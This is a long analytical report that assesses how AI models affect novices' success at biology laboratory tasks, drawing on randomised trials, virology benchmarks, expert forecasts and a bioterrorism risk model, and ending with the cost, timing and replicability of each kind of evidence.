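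Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial so that it would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect (90% power) if 18.8% of one group and 40.4% of the other finished. With the actual completion rates, a trial of that size could detect only a very large effect.

A rough normal approximation gives the size. If 6.6% of the internet group finish, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 5.5 percentage points. To be significant, the observed difference has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. For an 80% chance of getting there, the true difference has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, to allow for bad luck:

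required difference ≈ (1.645 + 0.84) × 5.5 ≈ 13.7 percentage points

The AI group's true completion rate would therefore have had to be about 20%, three times that of the internet group. With a two-sided test, which also checks whether AI lowered the completion rate, it would have had to be about 22%. This agrees reasonably well with Hong and colleagues' estimate that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of finishing and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. A company that read "no significant difference" as "no effect" could overlook a doubling of the odds, because this trial would usually have missed one.

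We can also apply Bayes' rule to the nine finishers, four of whom came from the AI group. If AI makes no difference, each finisher is about equally likely to come from either group, and this split would occur about 25% of the time. If AI doubles a beginner's chance of finishing, each finisher has a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI group, and the split would occur about 10% of the time. If AI triples a beginner's chance, the split would occur about 4% of the time.

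The result is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the chance of finishing. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely, and ruled out all others, should now think there is about a 71% chance that AI has no effect. That is a modest shift for eight weeks of work by 153 people. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, since the result is about six times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples the chance of finishing.

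Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and puts the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For the core sequence it estimates a factor of 1.32, even though the AI group did slightly worse there. This is because the model assumes that AI has similar effects on the different tasks, so the gain in cell culture raises the estimates for the rest. That assumption is doubtful if AI is good at guiding people through cell culture and bad at cloning. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than an analysis planned beforehand.

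The researchers also divided the last four tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group got through than of the other group. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17, apparently because it divides the work differently.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four. A few extra people who start well therefore keep their group ahead for most of the task. A model that accounts for this gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The most likely interpretation is that AI got more people started and helped them progress somewhat faster, with an unknown effect on whether they finished.

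### A pilot with the opposite problem

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States used a task that was too easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days. Five of them could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

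On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. The researchers detected the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the internet group. With groups this small, chance would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable to AI about a quarter of the time, and a final result at least this favourable about half the time. The trial therefore provides almost no information about the size of the effect. Staff also gave hints to anyone who was stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and may have hidden a difference between them.

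Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task is one that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because AI can't improve results much if most people succeed without it. The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If hardly anyone in either group finishes, the trial can detect only a very large effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a design that would have suited both trials, in which the work is divided into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Researchers then learn something about every stage from every participant.

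The researchers learned more from watching the volunteers than from the numerical results. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. o1 mostly avoided these errors, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A benchmark score would not show any of these problems. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such trials should stop testing for significance and concentrate on describing how people use the AI. That goes too far if the results will inform a decision about risk, which requires a rough estimate of the effect's size. But a ten-person study is too small to provide that estimate, though it can describe how people use the AI.

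### Was the advice wrong?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans recall in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some people took the Active Site result as proof that tacit knowledge protects us from chatbots. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, tested these explanations by reviewing the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks.

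They looked closely at cloning, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and pick a method for joining them before doing any work by hand. Both choices can be made at a desk, and a model with the relevant information should be able to help. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12, about one in five, went on to succeed. Most of the failures therefore seemed to happen during the practical work.

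But many of the 56 had requested a whole range of pieces that merely included the right ones. The notebooks showed which pieces they had really used, and the picture changed:

| Stage reached | AI users remaining (of 77) | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

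Of the 65 people who failed, 31 did so after a wrong choice unrelated to manual skill. In the conversations, the models often gave incorrect advice on these choices. Among the 29 people who chose correctly, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the low uplift may be due partly to the models' mistakes, and not only to the difficulty of manual work. They add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

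The finding about wrong choices seems sound, and it overturns the simplest sceptical reading of the trial. The 41% calls for more caution because the people who chose the right pieces were not a random sample. They may have been more careful, better at questioning the models, or quicker to notice a bad answer, and any of these would also help in the laboratory. If the other 31 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the AI group. If they had succeeded half as often, about 18 people would have completed it, or 24%. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be "as high as" 41%.

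Their coding also depends on each person's last attempt. Someone who began with the right pieces, ruined the experiment through a handling error and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having chosen the wrong ones. The records could show how often this happened. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at cloning without any AI advice, slightly more than in the AI group. Counting the internet group's wrong choices would help to show whether the AI advice led people to the wrong pieces or just failed to correct a mistake they would have made anyway.

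Even perfect advice on cloning would have had a limited effect on the main result. Only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus, a separate task for which the organisers supplied the DNA. Unless better advice on cloning had also freed up time for that task, at most those 14 people (18% of the group) could have completed the whole sequence. The difference from the internet group's five would have been significant, but only if all 14 had also succeeded at cloning.

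The reanalysis makes it likely that a trial with current models would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much. No one appears to have published a follow-up laboratory trial. A newer model that picks the right pieces of DNA when researchers give it an old conversation has corrected one known error. A beginner using it for eight weeks would meet other problems, including some that nobody recorded in 2025 because so few people got far enough to have them. SecureBio also builds the tests whose relevance the trial had put in doubt, so a repeat of the analysis by someone with no such interest would be useful.

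### What the gap says about the tests

The trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Active Site both studied beginners and used overlapping sets of models, so the models can't account for most of the difference between a 3.4-fold gain on paper and a 1.4-fold gain at a typical laboratory task. Part of the difference arises because 55% of people managed cell culture without AI, so AI couldn't have made success there more than 1.8 times as likely. But the AI group also did no better at cloning, where there was plenty of room to improve.

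Part of the explanation is that written tests leave out manual work, and 17 of the AI users failed at cloning after making all the right choices. The more surprising failures happened earlier, in the part of the task that most resembles a written test. Hong and colleagues had picked the AI models partly for their scores on benchmarks, including one about cloning, but beginners using those models still ended up with the wrong DNA. The cloning benchmark therefore had poor construct validity even for the desk work it was supposed to represent, at least when a beginner was asking the questions.

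A randomised trial in medicine found a similar result for a task that involved no manual work. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial, which had nearly 1,300 participants. They read scenarios written by doctors and had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, for example whether to go to hospital. The models did very well on standard tests of medical knowledge, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on search engines or their own judgement. Users often didn't know what information the model needed, and the replies mixed good and bad advice, which made the good advice hard to pick out.

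Both problems would be worse in a laboratory, where a beginner may not notice the one detail that matters. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 did much worse on low-quality questions, which beginners tend to write. Zhang and colleagues' novices had an easier job in this respect, because they received each problem in writing and could give the model the full text. That may explain much of why AI helped them so much more than it helped the people in the other two trials.

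Trusting the model helps only where it is usually right. Beginners who trusted it did better on the written tests, but in the cloning task, a beginner who trusted a confident wrong answer used the wrong DNA.

Some newer benchmarks give models problems that no expert has tidied up first. OpenAI built BioBasicsBench from raw experimental data partly because the tidy images chosen for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday work. Reilly and colleagues gave agents the records of a real laboratory without pointing out which ones mattered. These tests are closer to laboratory work, but they still have an AI read existing data and don't test whether a beginner could produce it.

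Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a large trial to find where AI helped people and where it failed them, then turning those moments into a benchmark for every new model. The Active Site conversations could already supply such a test, with beginners' unclear photographs and questions in their own words. A high score on it would be better evidence of uplift than a high score on questions written by virologists, but it could not show whether beginners would follow the advice correctly.

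### How far to trust the trial

A trial's results can also differ from AI's effect in real conditions. A METR post by one of the trial's organisers (2026) says it is not yet known whether such trials understate or overstate that effect, and both are easy to imagine.

The Active Site trial may have understated how much AI can help, because some participants made little use of the models. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment is often the quickest way to explain it. Some hardly used the models at all. Someone who spent a year with an AI system, or who had better software built around it, might get far more from it. The evidence that the trial understated the benefit is mixed. People who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but those who were struggling may have asked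 for help more often, which would hide a benefit. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users also came to think less of the models' help, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

An attacker would not face an eight-week deadline either, and could work at night. If AI gets people through the early steps faster, as the trial suggests, more of them might finish in six months than in two. But the internet group would also have got further with more time, and might have caught up.

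Other features of the trial made the work easier than an attacker's would be. Participants used a working laboratory with the materials in stock, so they did not have to buy supplies, set up equipment or hide their work. The organisers simplified some of the tasks and separated them so that failing one did not affect the next. The virus was also easier to make than many others. These features would raise the number of people who finish in both groups, so the 6.6% of the internet group who completed the core sequence should not be read as the share who could have made a weapon.

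It is less clear how these features affected the difference between the groups. If AI would have helped a lot with planning purchases or equipping a room, leaving those stages out made the uplift look too small. But if those stages are hard for reasons that AI can't change, they would have stopped people in both groups.

A few conditions affected only one group, so it is easier to tell which group they favoured. Hong and colleagues did not allow the internet group to post questions on forums or write to anyone. People without AI can do both outside the trial, so it may have compared AI with a weaker alternative than they really have. The missing safety classifiers also favoured the AI group. That may not have mattered much in 2025, since nearly 90% of AI users in Zhang and colleagues' trial gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards on the models they used. Hong and colleagues' trial overstates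 the help available to someone using a commercial model that blocks such requests effectively, but not to someone using a downloaded model with its safeguards removed.

An average over 77 students is also weak evidence about the most able people, who worry biosecurity experts most. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at producing the virus. If those successes were independent, we would expect one or two people to have managed both, but at least five did. Some beginners were evidently good across tasks, like the small minority in the last row of the seven-step table. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, Hong and colleagues found no type of participant whom AI clearly helped more. The trial had too few of the most able people, who are the most likely to get through a whole project, to measure uplift among them. Hong and colleagues therefore warn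 against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

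## Can expert forecasts turn arguments and scores into a risk estimate?

A trial can show that AI doubles the share of beginners who finish a laboratory task, but not how much more likely that makes an epidemic. Researchers have tried to estimate this in two ways. In structured forecasting, they ask many people the same precisely worded question and combine the answers, usually by taking the median. In a risk model, they estimate how many people could carry out an attack, how many would try, how often they would succeed and how much harm would follow, then multiply these estimates.

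### What experts expected from a high virology score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises what the institute calls the largest study yet of expert views on the subject. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate. Some worked at biosecurity think tanks or had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, both of which may attract people who already think the risk is high.

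Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some new ability. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by early 2026.

The 0.3% estimate had no condition attached, so it already includes whatever effect each expert thought AI might have by 2028. An expert who gave exactly 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the high score can't have thought the score more than 20% likely to come that soon. A 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already makes 0.3%, even if there is no risk otherwise.

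Most participants expected it to take until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the mark by April 2025. A TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh says the survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, so the forecast was out of date within months.

The fact that a model reached the score in 2025 does not mean that the risk is now 1.5%. People who imagine a score they expect in the 2030s may also imagine an AI that is better at everything else, including guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The model that reached the score was much less help than that. The institute's next survey, conducted after o3's result, also suggests that experts did not raise their forecasts to 1.5%, since the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The panel and wording were somewhat different, so the comparison is not clean, but a fivefold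 increase should have been visible.

Experts in the study also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a particular virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from AI. But participants had to assume these measures were in place, and anyone can already download models that outscore virologists on the VCT's text questions.

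### Forecasts of the Active Site trial

No one can check a forecast about 2028 yet, but a forecast of an experiment comes due in months. While its trial was still running, Active Site asked the institute to collect predictions of the main result, the share of beginners who would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists with what happened:

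| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The overall forecast for the internet group was not bad, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer finishers in a group of 76 about 9% of the time. Chance can't explain the error about the AI group, because a true rate of 27% would almost never produce as few as four finishers out of 77.

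The virologists overestimated beginners the most, although they knew the work best. Perhaps experts forget how much they had to learn, as the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed seem to have done. But the virologists also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, which was closer to the truth. Their median forecasts imply that AI would make success a third more likely, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. All these comparisons between groups are rough, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single noisy result.

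Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes in his post for METR that the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters. He found it very useful to have their predictions on record, because without them anyone could have claimed afterwards to have expected the result.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters, now knowing the trial's result, reconsidered the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems reasonable, because few participants finished the trial and the question also covered laboratory accidents, which have little to do with beginners using chatbots.

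The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate would be 0.7%. At 50% success, it would be 1.3%. They therefore think a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk.

They did not expect to see such a gain soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Progress may be faster than they forecast. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the trial's conversations, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

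So the institute's panels expected AI to take longer than it did to score well on a virology test, and they overestimated how much AI with such scores would help a beginner. Because these errors push a risk estimate in opposite directions, someone who made both could still reach a sensible estimate, but only by luck.

### A risk model, step by step

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published before the trial's results came out, presents a model that converts such results into a yearly risk. The model covers one threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, not directed by any state or organisation, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It divides the world's potential attackers into biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics,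 and everyone else. Where the table gives three figures, they are for these groups in that order.

| Input | Baseline | If AI gives substantial help | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000; 20 million; 200 million | Same | Measured: US statistics, scaled up to the world |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%; 1%; 0.1% | 40%; 11%; 1% | Judged: experts disagree strongly |
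| Share of those who would also succeed outside ideal conditions | 67%; 26%; 26% | Same | Judged, with help from records of terrorist plots |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3; 0.03; 0.01 | 0.3; 0.06; 0.02 | Judged from very few cases |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Judged |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | Measured for natural epidemics |

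For the biologists, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 people who could succeed. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of a successful release is 0.6% a year. The same calculation gives 0.16% for the graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. The total is about 0.8%, and the yearly chance of an epidemic is a fifth of that, or 0.16%. Righetti's median is slightly lower, at 0.15%, because he ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from a range instead of using single values.

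About three-quarters of this baseline risk comes from the biologists, although they are only a sixth of the people able to succeed. This is because Righetti thinks they are ten times as likely to try as the graduates, since they are more aware of the option and have a better chance of success.

The AI column describes a hypothetical future system that meets two conditions. In a trial, the share of graduates who complete the whole laboratory procedure within three months is ten percentage points higher with the system's help, and a panel of security experts grades its help with planning an attack as satisfactory. The inputs in that column give a yearly risk of 1.1%, seven times the baseline.

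The laboratory trial would measure only one of the changes behind that increase, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. That change alone would raise the risk from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the biologists and everyone else, which takes the risk to 0.69%. The rest of the increase comes from his plausible but unmeasured assumption that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try once AI made success more likely.

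The Active Site result suggests that the models of mid-2025 were well short of this scenario, even on easier tasks.

### Where the inputs come from

The number of attempts is the hardest input to estimate. In a 30-year period, Righetti counted about two attackers with science degrees who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. That is roughly 0.01 per million people a year. Known plots to assassinate US presidents gave a rate of about 0.1 per million. Some participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave answers as high as 100 per million, but he suspects they misread the question. He settled on 0.03 per million for graduates, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3. Public records also miss many plots. Some experts told him that the number of people in the United States who intend to use a particular poison could be over 30 times the official count.

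To calculate the chance of laboratory success, he had to estimate how long attackers would keep trying. Based on records of terrorist plots and the institute's survey, he assumed that the number still working halves whenever the time spent doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would still be working after three months and 8% after a year. By the survey's figures, 85% of the graduates' chance of success comes from people who keep going for at least six months. An eight-week trial provides little evidence about such people. If AI sped up the work enough for less patient attackers to finish, it would help a far larger group.

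Even the measured inputs involve judgement. Most of the historical estimates that Righetti compares put the average epidemic at between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The expected death toll therefore depends heavily on the probability someone assigns to an epidemic larger than almost any on record.

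Righetti's 90% range for the baseline risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a factor of 70. With AI, it runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his model and gave their own figures. Their median was 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it, close to his. Their individual estimates varied widely, and on several inputs some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 with AI, but these figures are the medians of his model's simulations. A few simulated outcomes are far worse than the rest, which pulls the average well above the median. If the results are log-normally distributed, as products of uncertain numbers often are, his published range implies an average about four times the median. The average is the better figure for weighing the cost of a safeguard against the deaths it might prevent.

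### Numbers that nobody can check

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues for relying on forecasts. It treats the results of an earlier tournament on existential risks as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. The participants included people with good track records, debated with experts, and had incentives to do well. The paper puts the burden of proof on anyone who would start from different numbers.

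It is fair to ask critics for a better estimate, but superforecasters earned their track records on questions that were resolved soon enough to score, and questions about large epidemics rarely are. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. A year without one favours the lower figure by 0.997 to 0.985, a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. The combined ratio would reach ten to one only after about 190 such years. A single epidemic would favour the higher figure by only five to one.

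Forecasters can get feedback on intermediate questions, such as the result of a trial, but being right about those may not help much with the final one. The 15 people who best predicted the Active Site results initially gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. That difference is small, given that the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about something other than how well beginners do in a laboratory, perhaps about how many people would try. The answers moved closer together in the second survey, which Parry and colleagues see as growing consensus. But participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so the convergence does not necessarily mean that the forecasts became more accurate.

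Agreement between the two methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti used the institute's survey for several of his inputs. The superforecasters who reviewed his model had taken part in that survey, and all the reviewers had read his reasoning before giving their own numbers. Similar models can produce very different estimates when different people supply the inputs, as happened with two analyses of nuclear terrorism that Righetti cites.

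The methods are more useful for showing what a disagreement is about. A sceptic and a worried person who both fill in Righetti's table may find that they agree about laboratory skill but differ a hundredfold about motive, in which case another laboratory trial won't resolve their disagreement. Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute levels. If the chance that a release becomes an epidemic were 2% instead of 20%, both of Righetti's risk estimates would fall tenfold, but AI would still multiply the risk by seven. That factor depends on the assumptions about AI's effects, and falls to about four if AI does not make anyone more likely to try, and to three if AI helps only the graduates.

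## What does each kind of evidence cost, and can it be repeated?

A risk estimate goes out of date when the measurements behind it do. Developers released four frontier models during the Active Site trial, so it matters how often anyone can afford to repeat the measurements.

In his SecureBio essay, Götting estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a well-powered uplift study costs millions, a jump he calls a "cost cliff". But Righetti argues in his METR post that cost is less of a barrier than people assume. He compares the $1.9 million cost of the Active Site trial with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

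Götting's and Righetti's figures mostly agree. Only LAB-Bench's cost falls well outside Götting's range, and that figure may be too high. It matches a $2,946,250 grant to FutureHouse in March 2024, listed in Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*. The grant covered two years' work on "benchmarks", in the plural, and FutureHouse announced LAB-Bench in 2024, so the money probably paid for later tests too. Both men also have a stake in the answer, since Götting's employer builds benchmarks and Righetti helped run the trial.

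| | First-principles argument | Benchmark | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Little beyond the author's time | $0.4 million (VCT) to at most $2.9 million (LAB-Bench) | $1.9 million (Active Site) |
| Time | Reading and writing | Up to two years to build, on FutureHouse's grant; quick to rerun | Over a year, including eight weeks in the laboratory |
| Staff | One author can be enough | Specialists to write questions and provide a human score | A team of four, plus 153 participants |
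| Shelf life | Until a fact it relies on changes | A few generations of models, in Götting's view | Righetti wants a new trial about every six months |

### Cost per model and cost per year

Götting and Righetti draw different conclusions from similar prices because Götting considers the cost of testing the next model, while Righetti considers the cost of each year of reassurance. Once a benchmark exists, running it again costs a fraction of the original price, although models that reason at great length can make even that expensive. But the period in which a benchmark can reassure people that models are worse than experts is now often only months, so each year of reassurance is expensive.

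The table below shows both measures. The number of models and the useful lives are illustrative, and the calculation excludes the cost of running the benchmarks.

| | Total cost | Cost per model (30 models per benchmark, one result per trial) | Assumed useful life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | $0.4 million | $13,000 | Six months | $0.8 million |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million | $97,000 | One year | $2.9 million |
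| Active Site trial | $1.9 million | $1.9 million | One year | $1.9 million |

The trial costs about 20 times as much per model as LAB-Bench and 140 times as much as VCT, but per year it costs less than LAB-Bench and only 2.4 times as much as VCT. Faster model releases lower a benchmark's cost per model because the cost is spread over more models. They also raise its cost per year, because a model beats the experts sooner and the benchmark then stops providing reassurance.

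The order in the last column could easily change under different assumptions. If LAB-Bench accounted for only half of FutureHouse's grant, it would cost less per year than the trial. Six months is also a generous estimate of how long VCT could give reassurance, since GPT-4o had already matched the median virologist. But a benchmark can remain useful for comparing models after it stops giving reassurance. Developers were still running versions of VCT in late 2026, and spread over a year and a half, its cost is about $0.27 million a year. Cost per model is the relevant figure for checking whether a new model is stronger than the last, and cost per year for checking whether beginners still can't do the work.

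Keeping a benchmark in use is cheap. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* records a grant of $18,550, about 1% of the cost of the trial, for a public website that tracks models' biology scores. Measuring how human experts perform on a benchmark can also be affordable. A study of expert performance on VCT received $37,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

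### Trials take longer than release cycles

Righetti writes in the METR post that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A trial can take many weeks to run, and the preparation takes longer. Active Site had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit participants.

Hong and colleagues added two of that summer's new models partway through the trial. The AI group got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The result, published six months later, therefore reflects a changing mix of models.

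How fast a trial goes out of date depends on its result. A commenter on Götting's SecureBio essay pointed out that if one model gives people uplift, its more capable successor presumably does too, so a positive result lasts. Active Site's trial found no significant uplift, and a result like that becomes weaker evidence as models improve. The control group's results last longer. Righetti says people had disagreed widely about what beginners could do without AI, and the trial gave them a baseline for judging later trials.

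Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a trial, limits trials more than money does. If each trial kept a team busy for a little over a year, starting one every six months would take three teams. He expects later trials to go faster now that Active Site has worked out how to run them. He suggests that AI companies could pool the cost, or that government institutes could run the trials. He also says a trial could run continuously, recruiting more people as new models come out.

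### Does the same test give the same result twice?

A benchmark can produce several defensible scores from a single set of runs. Reflection AI gave its Beam model three attempts at each of ten DNA design tasks. Two of the 30 attempts ran out of time, and Beam passed 23 of the other 28, or 82%. Counting the two timeouts as failures would lower the score to 77%. But Beam solved every task at least once, so its score for the best of three attempts was 100%. The 100% figure matters most if an attacker can check the output and try again, while the 82% figure is more relevant to someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

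Elicitation can also differ between runs. To repeat a score exactly, a team needs the original prompts, tools and limits as well as the questions.

Repeating a study also requires the original model, which may no longer exist. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had planned a cybersecurity study around public models that could run code and install software. The models later began refusing much more often, and the researcher could not get the earlier version back. If a company makes an unannounced change like this partway through a three-month trial, early and late participants receive different help from what appears to be the same model. Some of the researchers interviewed want companies to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

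Even with an identical model, a trial's result would vary between repeats because the participants would be different. In Active Site's internet group, five of 76 people finished, or 6.6%. If everyone in the group had a 6.6% chance of finishing, repeats with 76 new people would produce between one and nine finishers about 97% of the time.

One participant can determine the result of a smaller trial. In Reflection AI's 20-person planning exercise, the ten people using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and the ten using Beam averaged 0.4. One Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, and the other nine averaged 1.1. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The many scores of zero support that conclusion for most people, but ten people per model are too few to show how common people like the high scorer are, and an attacker could be one of them.

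### Can someone run it on the next model?

Benchmarks are strongest on cost and repeatability, and Reflection AI could put 13 models through the same questions. But test makers revise their questions and replace tests that have become too easy. Götting suggests running the old and new tests side by side for a while, so that some models have scores on both and the record stays continuous. He admits that frequent replacement leaves little time to learn what any one test measures.

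Rerunning a trial requires recruiting participants again. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's refusal benchmark, argues that uplift studies are too ethically constrained, expensive and slow to replace tests of models.

Righetti says that adding another model to a trial is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. Giving participants access to another model is straightforward, but measuring each model's effect takes more participants. Splitting Active Site's 77 AI users between two models would have left about 38 for each, and the trial was already too small.

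Conditions also change between a trial and its repeat. People get better at using AI, and one researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought that someone with no experience might get little from a chatbot now but succeed at the same task after six months of practice. Control groups change too. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools, though leaving them out did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions. As companies build AI into search engines and ordinary software, researchers will find it harder to keep a control group free of it, and "the internet without AI" will become a less realistic comparison. If each new trial instead lets its control group use last year's AI, every measured gain could look small while the total gain since 2023 becomes large. A researcher in the same interviews called this a "boiling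 frog" problem.

Staggered releases could provide a cheaper comparison. If a company gives a new model to some users a month before others for reasons unrelated to their skill, researchers can compare the two groups without recruiting anyone. This works for tasks whose results the company can see, such as writing software. It would be much harder for biology, because the company doesn't see what happens in the laboratory.

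### Can outsiders check it?

Anyone can run most of LAB-Bench because FutureHouse published 80% of the questions, keeping the rest private to detect leakage. SecureBio keeps its most sensitive questions private but shares them with selected teams, and Meta and Reflection AI have both run its tests on their own machines. Other teams can therefore repeat tests that use private questions, but only if SecureBio gives them access.

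Secrecy can also change what a test measures. The experts who wrote the marking scheme for Reflection AI's planning exercise left out several key indicators of a workable plan so that the scheme would not help an attacker. This was responsible, but it means that a plan could score highly and still lack something essential, and that readers can't judge how often this would happen.

Outsiders know least about the trials that companies run. Of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, nine had been published, four were under review, and the researchers expected the other three to remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee said that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan.

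*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common risk limits across companies, finds this problem in Anthropic's trials with experts, which have no standard design and which nobody else can replicate. It reports that the measured uplift rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, or a different group of participants may have gotten less out of it. Repeating the trial on the same model would help to settle that, but only Anthropic could do it.

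Active Site was much more open. It registered its main outcome before the trial and its analysis plan before anyone knew which results came from which group, and it published the criteria for each task. Hong and colleagues also disclosed their changes, including a cut, made after the trial but before unblinding, in the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original target. Another team could follow the same design but would need to know about that cut to get comparable numbers.

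The AI industry partly funds the public evidence about its own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board that approved publication of the trial, although neither funder had authority over the design. According to its *Latest from the FMF*, the Forum also supported the development of VCT through the AI Safety Fund. This funding makes it more valuable for someone without industry money to repeat the work, though it is not a sign that either result is wrong.

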